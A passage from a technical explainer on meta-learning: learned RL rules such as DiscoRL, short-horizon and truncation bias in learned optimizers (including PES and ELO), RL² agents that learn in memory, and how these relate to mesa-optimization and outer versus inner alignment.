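Suppose, for example, that an agent chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each, and the meta-network outputs target probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With the usual choice of $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gradient for each action's score is the agent's probability minus the target, which is −0.3 for the first action and 0.3 for the second. A gradient step with learning rate 1 moves the scores from 0 and 0 to 0.3 and −0.3, which raises the first action's probability to about 0.65. The agent's outputs have now changed, so the meta-network may produce a different target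 at the next update.

In meta-training, a population of agents learns in many environments, all with the same meta-network. The outer loop adjusts the meta-network's weights $\varphi$ by the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\varphi J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\varphi \theta)\,(\nabla_\theta J)\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta J$ measures how an agent's return $J$ responds to its parameters, and $\nabla_\varphi \theta$ measures how those parameters respond to a change in the rule that trained them. As in MAML, the outer loop differentiates through the inner updates. DiscoRL's meta-network starts with random weights, so the first agents in the population follow a random learning rule. After meta-training, the meta-network's weights stay fixed while it trains new agents from scratch.

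DeepMind meta-trained one rule, Disco57, on the 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark. According to the notes, agents trained with it scored 13.86 on those games, higher than previously published hand-designed rules. The score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. The test used new agents but the same games as meta-training, so the result by itself shows how well an outer loop can fit a learning rule to a known set of tasks.

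Results from other environments are better evidence of whether the rule is general. Disco57 beat the published methods it was compared with on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. On NetHack, a long, complex dungeon game, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition, without the game-specific rewards and subtasks that people often add. DeepMind then meta-trained Disco103 on Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. According to the *Paper Notes*, it was about as good as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark reported. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero, a strong planning agent, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, though neither game was in its meta-training.

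Oh and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to more numerous and more varied environments. That is plausible, but Disco103 also used nearly twice as much computation (2,048 specialized processor cores for 60 hours, compared with 1,024 cores for 64 hours for Disco57). Comparing the two rules therefore cannot separate the effect of more varied environments from the effect of more computation.

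Like learned optimizers, the vectors contain a mixture of old and new ideas. Predictions of later steps strongly affect the current targets, so the outer loop rediscovered bootstrapping. But the predictions differ from ordinary values. They often spike before large rewards, and they carry information about how random the agent's policy will be later. They also depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and value do. No one has yet fully explained what each number means.

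The released rule has had few independent tests so far, and their results are less favorable. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, a well-known hand-designed algorithm, on six games with five agents each. Disco103 had the higher average on Qbert (874 against 409) and Seaquest (441 against 389), and DQN had the higher average on the other four, including Breakout (9.2 against 1.6). Gaspard's agents were small, read the Atari console's memory rather than the screen, and trained for 4 million steps, far fewer than in DeepMind's own evaluation. The test doesn't contradict DeepMind's results, but it gives people with little compute reason to doubt that the learned rule is the better choice.

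### Where a DiscoRL agent's objective comes from

A DiscoRL agent performs ordinary gradient descent on an explicit loss. People wrote the form of that loss, but a trained meta-network produces the targets inside it. Reward influences the policy's target only as one of the meta-network's inputs. The program contains no formula for turning reward into a target, so outer-loop training has to create that connection.

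Gaspard ran a small version of DeepMind's procedure on 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. Before meta-training, agents trained by the meta-network scored almost exactly as if they were acting at random. After meta-training, new agents beat the earlier ones on all 26 games tested, though DQN still did better on most of them. The program and the kind of reward the meta-network received were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the meta-network's weights.

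This puts DiscoRL closer to mesa-optimization than a learned optimizer is. The meta-network, the agent and gradient descent together search for parameters that match an explicit target that no programmer specified. DiscoRL is still meta-optimization in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because producing well-trained agents is its assigned task. Meta-training favours targets that lead to high return in the environments used, with no guarantee that they do so elsewhere. In Gaspard's runs on Space Invaders, three agents under the meta-trained rule scored between 271 and 284, while two scored 19 and 34, well below the average of 150 under the untrained rule. The scores are not enough to determine whether those two agents matched bad targets or learning broke down before they could match good ones.

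An agent's return is an even less reliable measure of its skill when another agent is learning alongside it. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103, which comes from single-agent environments, to train an agent with a partner that was also learning. In a short navigation experiment, the pair's return rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before any training. The apparent progress had come from the partner, or from habits that only worked between the two. In a flocking task, agents also did worse with unfamiliar partners than their team results suggested. This gap was larger for a hand-designed algorithm, so the problem isn't limited to learned rules.

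Some update rules don't use a target. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes a meta-network that, in two-action games, directly outputs the change to the policy's log-odds. An output of 0.6 would raise a probability of 0.5 to about 0.65, as the gradient step does in the example above. The network takes the agent's payoffs as input, but the inner loop has no explicit loss to inspect, so it is less clear that such a learner has an inner objective.

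### Other ways to arrive at a rule

Researchers now have other ways to produce these rules besides tuning a neural network in an outer loop. A 2025 study by Goldie and colleagues compared five methods. The baseline, black-box learning, trained a network either with gradients, as in DiscoRL, or with an evolution strategy, which tries many slightly altered copies of the weights and moves towards the ones that score well. For the second and third methods, they trained another network, either the same size or smaller, to imitate the trained rule. For the fourth, they searched for a formula that gave similar outputs. For the fifth, they gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, a known algorithm and asked it to propose improved versions as code, with the test scores of earlier proposals as feedback.

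They applied these methods to several kinds of rule, including LPG, OPEN and No Features, a simpler optimizer whose only inputs were the parameter, its gradient and momentum. In another rule, LPO, the only learned part was the penalty that PPO uses to discourage large changes to the policy. The part of LPO's objective that favours higher reward is still hand-written, so people supply more of its inner objective than of DiscoRL's. LPG was meta-trained in grid worlds, and the other rules were meta-trained on either a simulated four-legged robot or four simplified Atari games. The tests added environments such as a simulated humanoid and a survival game.

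| Learned rule | In the meta-training environments | In other environments |
|---|---|---|
| LPO | Language model's version clearly worst | Language model's version best |
| No Features | Language model's version best | Language model's version best |
| OPEN without memory | Language model and formula search failed | Language model and formula search failed; same-size imitation sometimes helped slightly |
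| OPEN with memory | Black-box rule did well; imitations poor | Language model's version beat the black-box rule |
| LPG | Not compared | Imitations had higher averages than the original, with wide uncertainty |

The language model's successes had much to do with the hand-designed algorithms it started from. Its LPO replacements stayed close to PPO, and its best version of OPEN with memory was nearly Adam. Such algorithms already work in a wide range of environments, so a rule that barely departs from them will too. Goldie and colleagues also tuned settings such as the learning rate for each test environment when they used the language model's algorithms, an advantage that the black-box rules lacked. For LPG they had no suitable known algorithm to start from, so they could not use the method. Each rule came from a single meta-training run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

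Only black-box learning could make good use of the inputs when a rule had many of them, as OPEN does. O3-mini could not, even with an explanation of each input, though newer language models might. Goldie and colleagues rate black-box learning as the most scalable of the five methods, but they rate the rules it produces as almost completely uninterpretable. Language models propose rules as readable code with an explanation.

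Readable code can still overfit the tasks it was developed on. A follow-up paper, *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presents a program that generates tasks for AI agents that write learning algorithms. The program hides the test datasets from the agent until the algorithm is finished. The algorithms often did worse on these test datasets than on the ones the agents had used during development.

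## Training over short horizons and the bias it causes

The outer loop usually scores a learner on much shorter runs than it will face in use, mainly because full-length runs would take too much computation. Every outer update needs at least one inner run, and outer training takes thousands of updates. If a learned optimizer is meant to train networks for 100,000 steps, then 10,000 outer updates on full-length runs would take at least a billion inner steps. Researchers therefore choose a horizon of a few hundred or a few thousand steps and hope the learner will keep working well beyond it.

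Wu, Ren and colleagues (*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, 2018) showed that meta-training over short horizons often favours learning rates that are far too small for long runs.

### A quadratic with noise

Their explanation uses a model simple enough to solve. The loss is a sum of parabolas, one for each parameter, and parabola $i$ has curvature $h_i$. At every step the optimizer uses the correct curvatures, but random noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$ shifts the minimum of parabola $i$. This noise represents the effect of computing each gradient from a small random batch of data, as real training does.

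Let $A_i$ be the expected squared distance of parameter $i$ from its true optimum. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ changes it to

$$A_i' = (1-\alpha h_i)^2 A_i + \alpha^2 h_i^2 \sigma_i^2$$

The first term is progress towards the optimum, and the second is noise that the step adds. No optimizer can remove the part of the loss that comes from the shifting minima. The rest, called the excess loss, is $\tfrac12\sum_i h_i A_i$.

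A greedy optimizer picks the $\alpha$ that makes the loss as low as possible after the next step. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2 A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3\,(A_i + \sigma_i^2)}$$

This is a one-step horizon, the shortest possible. Steep directions dominate both sums because the formula squares and cubes the curvatures.

Take two parameters with curvatures 1 and 0.01, noise variances 1 and 100, and starting squared distances 1 and 100. Each then contributes 0.5 to a starting excess loss of 1. The greedy rule begins with a rate of 0.50, but within a hundred steps it has cut the rate to about 0.02. Compare a schedule that holds the rate at 0.5 for 900 steps and then lowers it through 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on down to 1/103. Iterating the formulas gives these excess losses:

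| Steps taken | Greedy rate | 0.5 held, then lowered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 900 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.006 |

An outer loop that scored these two schedules over 20 steps would select the greedy one, even though its final excess loss is more than fifty times the other's.

After 1,000 greedy steps, the steep parameter is almost at its optimum, but the shallow one's squared distance is still 68 out of 100, and at a learning rate of 0.014 it barely moves. Raising the learning rate back to 0.5 would help it, but the first such step would add enough noise along the steep direction to raise the loss by about 0.12, while progress along the shallow direction would lower it by only about 0.003. Under the held schedule, that noise keeps the steep parameter hovering at a squared distance of 1/3 for 900 steps while the shallow one approaches its optimum.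 The final 100 steps then remove most of the noise.

The bias arises only with both noise and uneven curvature. With a single parameter, the greedy rate is $A/\big(h(A+\sigma^2)\big)$, and Wu and colleagues proved that this rate is also optimal for every longer horizon. A smaller $A$ now always allows a smaller $A$ later, so a less greedy rate never helps. The same holds for many parameters with equal curvatures and equal noise. Conflict arises only when one learning rate has to serve both a steep direction, where a low rate works better, and a shallow one, where a high rate does.

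Without noise, on the other hand, a high rate lets nothing in, so there is no reason to lower it early. If the noise in the example is zero, the greedy rule's second rate is about 50, and ten greedy steps bring the loss below 0.001. (The general theorem for noise-free quadratics requires choosing momentum greedily along with the learning rate. Greedy steps without momentum can be slow on less convenient starting points.)

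Wu and colleagues also ran a version with 1,000 parameters, tuning both learning rate and momentum. After 250 steps, the greedy schedule reached a loss of 63.86, the best fixed settings reached 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. This last schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell.

### The same bias in neural networks

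The model would matter little if real networks behaved otherwise. To find out, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits with the schedule

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1+t/5000)^{\beta}}$$

and let an outer loop choose the initial rate $\alpha_0$ and the decay exponent $\beta$ for horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The exponents chosen for the shortest and longest horizons differed by a factor of more than a hundred, with the short horizon favouring much faster decay. When they then trained networks for 20,000 steps, the schedule from the 100-step horizon left a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule from the 20,000-step horizon. Classification errors differed less, but the network with the 100-step schedule was badly undertrained, and even the 1,000-step schedule gave a noticeably worse test error.

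In another experiment, the outer loop adjusted the learning rate and momentum during training, looking five steps ahead. The learning rate soon collapsed, whatever its starting value, both on the digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When the look-ahead used one batch for all five steps, which removed its noise, the outer loop instead set rates so large that training became unstable. That also fits the model, since a look-ahead without noise doesn't account for the effects of noise.

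Learned optimizers can inherit the problem even without an explicit learning rate, because a rule can shrink its steps over a run in other ways, such as dividing by a growing sum of past squared gradients. But a short training horizon suits few-shot learning, because the real task also gives the learner only a handful of examples and a few steps.

Some greedy methods are useful despite this bias. Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021), in *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, tune the learning rate and other settings during a single training run, using derivatives that cover only the previous five steps. They acknowledge the risk of short-horizon bias but still report practical gains. Their runs started from random settings, many of them bad, and moving from a bad setting to a decent one is easier than finding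 the best schedule for a long run.

The bias can also arise when the outer loop doesn't use gradients. In *OPTScientist*, a 2026 system, language-model agents write new optimizers as short programs and test most of them with little compute. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that these tests can favour brittle candidates, so they choose the final optimizer using long training runs. Only the few candidates left at the end of the search need these runs, but the search may already have discarded a good optimizer that starts slowly.

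### A short objective and a wrong gradient

In the cases so far, the outer objective itself has covered a short horizon. An outer loop can also have a long-horizon objective but follow a poor estimate of its gradient. These two faults produce similar optimizers but need different fixes.

A program can compute the outer gradient exactly by applying the chain rule backwards through a whole inner run, which is called *backpropagation through time*. The learned parameters $\varphi$ act at every step, and what they do at each step affects the loss at that step and at every later one. The full gradient adds up all of these effects.

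*Truncated* backpropagation cuts the run into segments. The optimizee continues from one segment to the next, so late stages of training are still scored. But within each segment, the gradient treats the starting state as a constant and leaves out how $\varphi$ helped to produce it. A run of 10,000 steps has about 50 million pairs in which an earlier step affects a later one. With segments of 100 steps, the truncated gradient includes about 1% of them. The missing pairs are the long-range ones, which provide most of the reason to use a high learning rate in the quadratic example.

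Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, showed that training on short segments of a run can move a setting in the wrong direction. They used an outer loop to tune only Adam's learning rate for a small digit classifier trained for 10,000 steps. The starting value, 0.001, was already close to the best. With short segments, the outer loop lowered the rate, away from the optimum, and the full-run loss got worse. The summed gradient from short segments tended to point opposite to the true gradient. With segments of 1,000 steps or the full 10,000, the outer loop raised the rate and the loss fell.

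Using long segments instead creates a different problem. For plain gradient descent, the effect of an early step on the final loss contains a product of factors $(1-\alpha h)$, one for every step in between. With many parameters, the factors are matrices. If the factors are slightly larger than 1 in size, the product explodes. Multiplying 1,000 factors of 1.01 gives about 21,000, and multiplying 10,000 gives a number with 44 digits.

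The outer loss can also become jagged. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with a curve with two valleys. An optimizer with low momentum settles in the first valley, one with more momentum rolls through to the second, and one with still more swings between them before settling. After many steps, a tiny change in momentum can change which valley the optimizer ends in, making the loss jump. The gradient at such a point is enormous but gives almost no information about which setting is better overall.

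Their remedy was to minimize a smoothed version of the outer loss, averaged over small random changes to $\varphi$. They estimated its gradient with both backpropagation and an evolution strategy, and gave more weight to whichever estimate was less noisy at the time. The weighting mattered a great deal because the noise in the two estimates could differ by as much as twenty orders of magnitude. They also lengthened the segments gradually, from 50 steps to 10,000.

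The resulting optimizer trained small image classifiers. On most of 100 held-out tasks, it beat a version of Adam with eight settings tuned over more than 2,000 combinations. Outer training converged poorly when the segments stayed at 10 or 100 steps. When the segments were 1,000 steps long from the beginning, results varied widely between runs.

### Carrying the perturbations forward

*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) introduces PES, a method that keeps the short segments but removes the truncation bias. It does this by changing how an evolution strategy assigns credit.

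An ordinary evolution strategy adds a random perturbation $\varepsilon$ to $\varphi$, runs the learner and multiplies the perturbation by the loss. The average of these products over many perturbations points in the direction in which the blurred loss rises. The truncated version cuts the run into segments, draws a new perturbation for each one and multiplies each segment's loss by that segment's perturbation alone. The effect of earlier perturbations on a later segment's loss therefore averages out as noise.

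In PES, each perturbed copy of $\varphi$ keeps its own optimizee from one segment to the next and also keeps a running sum of its perturbations, $\xi_t = \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. The estimate is

$$g = \frac{1}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \xi_t\, L_t\Big]$$

where $L_t$ is the loss over segment $t$ and $s^2$ is the variance of each perturbation. Suppose that a larger step size in segment 1 leads to a lower loss in segment 2. The truncated method multiplies the second loss by $\varepsilon_2$ only and misses the connection, while PES multiplies it by $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ and picks it up.

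Vicol and colleagues proved that this estimate is unbiased for the blurred loss, and for the true loss when that is quadratic. The proof assumes that $\varphi$ stays fixed over the run, but the outer loop changes $\varphi$ after every segment. An optimizee halfway through its run has therefore been trained partly with older values of $\varphi$, which introduces an error that stays small if the outer steps are small. PES also has to average out more noise when a run has many segments.

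In the tests, the bias disappeared. One toy problem has a single parameter whose gradient has the wrong sign when estimated from short segments. Truncated backpropagation failed on it with segments of 1 or 10 steps, while PES, using 1,000 copies, did nearly as well as an exact method. On a digit classifier with 5,000-step runs and the same kind of schedule Wu and colleagues had used, the truncated evolution strategy settled on poor values, while PES found good ones. PES also trained a better learned optimizer than the truncated strategy did, using segments of only 4 steps in runs of 1,000.

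But PES estimates the gradient of whatever objective it is given. If the runs end at step 1,000, it gives the right gradient for those 1,000 steps but does not account for the 99,000 steps a user may add later. In the quadratic example, the greedy schedule would still come out ahead in an exact comparison over 20 steps.

### Getting further into a run

The obvious way to fix a short-horizon objective is to train over longer runs, and much recent work has gone into making these practical. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues presented Efficient Long-Horizon learning (ELO), a meta-training method that uses PES to estimate gradients.

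A common recipe for training a learned optimizer draws the length of each run from between 100 and 2,000 steps, with short lengths more likely, and always starts from a new random network. Fewer than a quarter of the runs get past step 1,000, but all of them repeat the first hundred steps, which the learned optimizer soon handles well.

ELO therefore keeps a *resume buffer*. After each run, the program finds the step at which the optimizee's loss was lowest, just before training stalled or diverged, and saves the complete state at that step. In the main setting, the next run starts from the saved state with probability 0.8 and from a new network otherwise. This lets runs of at most 2,000 steps link up into much longer ones. As the probability of resuming increased from 0.1 to 0.9, the latest step that training reached rose from 5,153 to 91,221.

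The program also saves the accumulated perturbations, and Huang and colleagues argue that the PES estimate therefore stays unbiased. They treat those perturbations as ordinary random draws, but the perturbations influenced the losses used to select the buffer's step, so a small bias may well remain.

On its own, the buffer made outer training unstable, because it put an untrained optimizer into the hardest part of a run. ELO prevents this by adding guidance from a hand-designed expert. At first, the optimizee follows the expert's updates, and the learned optimizer is scored only on how closely its own updates match them. Direction counts for 70% of that score and size for 30%. During outer training, the scoring shifts steadily toward the optimizee's own loss, and the optimizee shifts toward following the learned optimizer's updates. The best expert for small_fc, the small per-parameter network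 described earlier, was Adam. For Celo2 it was Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer that works on whole weight matrices.

All outer training used four tiny image tasks and a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, and took less than seven hours on a single H100 processor. The resulting optimizers then trained full-sized image classifiers on ImageNet for 50,000 steps:

| Optimizer | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 |
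|---|---|---|
| small_fc, usual meta-training | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| small_fc with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2, usual meta-training | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| AdamW, hand-designed | 75.8% | 74.0% |

In language modelling, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon on models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was best at 1.3 billion.

The rise from 32.1% to 75.2% can't all be attributed to correcting the short-horizon bias. These tests changed the size and kind of network as well as the length of the run, and the learned optimizer got a good deal of guidance from the expert on handling both. In tests on the smallest language model, guidance improved results substantially even without the buffer. Adding the buffer improved them further, and this extra gain grew as training went on, as one would expect if the buffer led to better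 handling of late steps.

Short-horizon bias can also affect the choice of settings for meta-training. On a 10,000-step image task, Huang and colleagues compared several probabilities of resuming, and the lowest, 0.1, did best. On the 124-million-parameter language model, which trains for about 19,000 steps, high probabilities did better. Relying on the image task alone would have led them to choose a setting that gave the optimizer little practice at late steps.

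### Agents with short lives

In reinforcement learning, the same bias appears as too little exploration. Exploring lowers reward now and raises it, if at all, in later episodes.

Suppose an agent has $n$ episodes in each task. A familiar action earns 0.5 per episode. An untried action has a 0.2 probability of earning 1 in every episode of the task, and otherwise it always earns nothing. An agent that tries the new action once, and continues only if it earns 1, averages a total of $0.6n - 0.4$. An agent that never tries it gets $0.5n$, so exploring is worthwhile only if there are more than four episodes. If the outer loop trains agents on three-episode tasks, the best agent never explores. In a task with 100 episodes, that agent earns 50, while the one that explores averages 59.6.

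Longer lifetimes alone may not fix this. Early in outer training, the agent hasn't yet learned to return to an action that gave a high reward. Trying the new action then lowers its reward by 0.3 on average and brings no later benefit, so the outer loop discourages trying it before the agent can use what it finds.

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) deals with this by training two policies. The first explores for several episodes, and the second uses the record of those episodes to play one more for reward. The exploring policy is trained on how well the second policy does, so an exploratory episode that earns no reward can still count as a success. Over a lifetime of $n$ episodes, the combined agent explores for the first $k$ and exploits for the remaining $n-k$. The choice of $k$ still depends on $n$, but $k$ is an explicit number that people can inspect and change, whereas in an ordinary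 recurrent agent the balance between exploring and exploiting is implicit in the weights.

*Bootstrapped meta-gradients* are meant to extend the horizon without scoring the extra steps directly. In *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021), the current update rule runs past the usual horizon, and the resulting learner becomes a target. The outer loop then adjusts the rule so that the learner gets closer to that target within the original number of steps. As in temporal-difference learning, the learner's later output serves as the target for an earlier one. The method improved on the best published Atari results of its time. It could also train the setting that controls how often an agent acts at random, which affects reward only after a delay.

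A target of this kind is only as good as the rule that produces it. Running an overly cautious rule for longer still gives an overly cautious target, so the targets need some grounding in actual performance, according to the 2021 paper. In an experiment in *Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context Pruned Meta-Learning* (2023), bootstrapping improved results even when training and testing used the same number of steps, which left no gap in horizon to close. Part of the method's benefit must therefore come from something else, perhaps the steadier training that the paper also reports.

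### An outer failure, and how it could be an inner one

When a learned optimizer trained on a 100-step outer objective cuts its step size too early, it makes the quick early progress that the objective rewards, but its designers wanted well-trained networks. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, this mismatch between the objective and what the designers wanted is a failure of outer alignment, though it can look like inner misalignment at first.

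The experiments of Wu and colleagues support this reading. They gave their outer loop exact gradients and far more computation than would be practical, so that any failure could be attributed to the objective rather than to weak optimization. In early trials, a weaker outer loop sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to work well over long runs. Wu and colleagues warned against relying on such luck because better outer training would then make the results worse, so the objective itself needs to be fixed.

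Metz and colleagues saw a similar failure that was not caused by short horizons. An optimizer they meta-trained on training loss lowered that loss very fast, but its networks did poorly on test data. When they instead used loss on separate validation data as the outer objective, the networks' test loss fell below that of the tuned baselines. The first optimizer had done what it was meta-trained to do, because its outer objective included only training data.

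Truncation bias fits neither category well. The designers may have written the right objective, but the outer loop fails to optimize it, and the learner scores badly even on its training tasks, where a pseudo-aligned learner would score well. Running the learner for its full training horizon and checking its score can therefore reveal truncation bias, but not pseudo-alignment.

A short-sighted learner would be an inner failure if it used a short-term criterion of its own even though the outer objective was long-term, the gradient was sound and the training score was good. The theorem about the single parameter shows how this could happen, because on quadratics with equal curvatures and equal noise, the greedy learning rate is the best one for every horizon. An outer loop that scored optimizers over a million steps, but only on problems like these, would give the same score to a learner that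 minimizes the next loss and one that minimizes the final loss. The two learners would behave differently on problems with noise and uneven curvature, where the first would keep lowering the loss competently for a while but do worse in the long run. This would be similar to the maze agent that learned to seek red things because all the doors were red.

Even then, a shrinking step size would not be enough to show that the optimizer has a short-term objective, because it might just have memorized a schedule. Of small_fc's 39 inputs, 11 encode the number of steps taken so far, on time scales from 1 to 100,000. In runs of 2,000 steps, the slowest of these inputs moves only from −0.76 to −0.75. At step 50,000 it is −0.46, a value the network never received in training, so its behavior there may not reflect any objective.

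Removing the noise from the quadratic example would partly separate these possibilities. A greedy learner should then raise its learning rate from about 1 to about 50 on the second step, because that would lower the next loss the most, while a memorized schedule would keep shrinking the rate. A learner that raised its rate in this way would be adapting its steps to a short-term criterion, but it could do so without search, by applying a fixed formula such as the greedy one.

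## Agents that learn in their memory while their weights stay fixed

A recurrent agent such as RL² must store what it learns about a task in its own hidden state because, unlike a learned optimizer, it has no other network whose weights it can change.

Duan and colleagues divided RL²'s training into *trials*, each a fixed number of episodes on one task. At every step, the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed, and a *termination flag*, which is 1 when an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. Between two episodes of a trial, the program returns the agent to a starting position but leaves its hidden state alone. Between trials, it clears the hidden state and draws a new task. The outer loop looks for weights $\varphi$ that maximize

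$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $M$ is the task and $N$ is the number of steps in all the trial's episodes together.

The sum includes rewards from several episodes, so a reward in the second episode can reinforce an action in the first. In a maze where each step reduces the total reward by 0.04, a ten-step detour reduces it by 0.4. If the detour reveals a route that saves fifteen steps in the next episode, the agent gains 0.6 there, or a little less after discounting. Training on single episodes would only penalize the detour. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the work that led to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, describes the need to explore as implicit in the total over several episodes.

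Wang and colleagues presented almost the same method in the same month, but their network receives no termination flag. They use "episode" for what Duan and colleagues call a trial.

### Scores against hand-designed methods

Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on slot machines whose payout probabilities were drawn independently between 0 and 1. They varied the number of machines and the number of pulls, and averaged the total reward over 1,000 new problems for each setting:

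| Pulls | Machines | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Upper confidence bound | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

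RL² matched or nearly matched the best hand-designed methods up to 100 pulls. It could slightly beat the Gittins index because that method is optimal for an endless run with discounted rewards, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² fell clearly behind. To find out why, they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index's choices, and it then performed as well as the index. The network could therefore run a better algorithm than the one the outer loop had found.

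The discount factor of 0.99 per step may have contributed. A reward 250 pulls ahead counts for about 8% of its value, so an early pull that improved rewards in the second half of a 500-pull trial earned little credit for it under the outer objective.

The next tests used random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, where an action affects both the reward and the next state. Each episode lasted 10 steps. Over 10 episodes, RL² collected a total reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best of six hand-designed methods, and over 25 episodes it collected 445.7 against 427.8. Over 100 episodes, RL² collected 1,913.7, less than the 1,973.9 of the best hand-designed method. That method draws a plausible model of the problem at the start of each episode and acts on an optimistic version of it. Duan and colleagues think RL² did well in short trials because it stopped exploring sooner. Each problem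 has 450 free transition probabilities and 50 average rewards, which is too many to learn in the 100 steps that ten episodes provide.

In the mazes, the network saw only images from the agent's own point of view. It trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each, and was tested on 1,000 others. The average successful run took 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and the second run was no longer than the first in 91.7% of the mazes. In larger mazes than any in training, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8 steps, and the second run was no longer than the first in only 71.4% of mazes. When the agent got three more episodes in a small maze, its runs stayed at 43 or 44 steps, so it kept most of its gain but stopped improving. It also sometimes forgot the target and searched for it again.

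These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the network's starting weights. No rival method was tested in the mazes, so the evidence is the difference between the agent's own first and second episodes. The test mazes were new, so the agent could not have memorized them during training. A more convincing test would swap the maze between episodes while keeping the hidden state, because an agent that relied on what it had learned about the first maze should then lose its advantage. Wang and colleagues describe a different useful control, from an experiment with a fixed maze and a moving goal. An agent with memory needed about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits, while a network without memory showed no such improvement.

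### Recognizing a task or learning it

If the weights are frozen, any learning must take place in the network's memory, but this doesn't show how much the network learns. It might only recognize a task whose solution is already in its weights, as GPT-3 might when it is given examples of translation.

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments looks at first like sophisticated learning. The agent gets five pulls and can choose any of eleven arms each time. One of the first ten arms pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays one tenth of the good arm's number, so a payout of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the good one. Pulling the eleventh arm first earns 0.55 on average, less than the 1.4 from an ordinary arm, but the agent can then pull the good arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying ordinary arms one by one and staying with the good one if it turns up averages only 11. The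 trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the good arm, while Thompson sampling and the upper-confidence-bound rule did not use the clue.

The outer loop had clearly produced a rule that gives up reward to get information. But the clue was always in the same place and used the same code, so the weights could store which arm to choose after each of the ten possible clues. Within a task, the hidden state would then only have to record which clue the agent had seen.

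The independent slot machines demand more, because a test problem is almost certain to be new and the network has to estimate its payout probabilities from payouts. Another experiment, based on a study of monkeys from 1949 by the psychologist Harry Harlow, falls in between. The network chose repeatedly between two pictures, one of which was always the rewarded one, although their positions changed. The test pictures were new, so the network couldn't have learned in training which one to choose. After seeing the result of its first choice, it picked the right picture every time. The weights could hold the general rule that one picture is always right, but the hidden state had to hold what this particular picture looked like. (On the Bayesian account of meta-learning, recognition and learning are both ways of narrowing down which task one is in, so the difference is a matter of degree.)

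### A model of the prefrontal cortex

Two years later, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) proposed that the brain contains a similar pair of loops. In the standard theory of reward learning, the chemical dopamine carries a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and this signal gradually changes the connections between neurons. But activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also tracks recent choices and rewards, and looks like a reinforcement learning algorithm of its own. In their proposal, dopamine drives the outer loop, and the activity of the prefrontal cortex and the regions connected to it is the inner loop.

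They name three conditions that they consider sufficient for this arrangement to arise when they occur together:

1. The system is a recurrent network whose inputs carry information about its actions and rewards as well as its observations.
2. A *model-free* reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its weights. Such an algorithm reinforces actions that led to reward, without planning ahead using a model of the environment.
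3. The environment presents a series of related tasks.

Simulations support this claim. In one, the payout probabilities sometimes stayed steady and sometimes changed often. With its weights frozen, the network relied more on recent results in the unstable periods, as people do. About 37% of its memory units tracked how unstable the task was. Its effective learning rate within the task was several orders of magnitude larger than the outer loop's 0.00005, so the inner loop was clearly not a slowed-down copy of the outer one.

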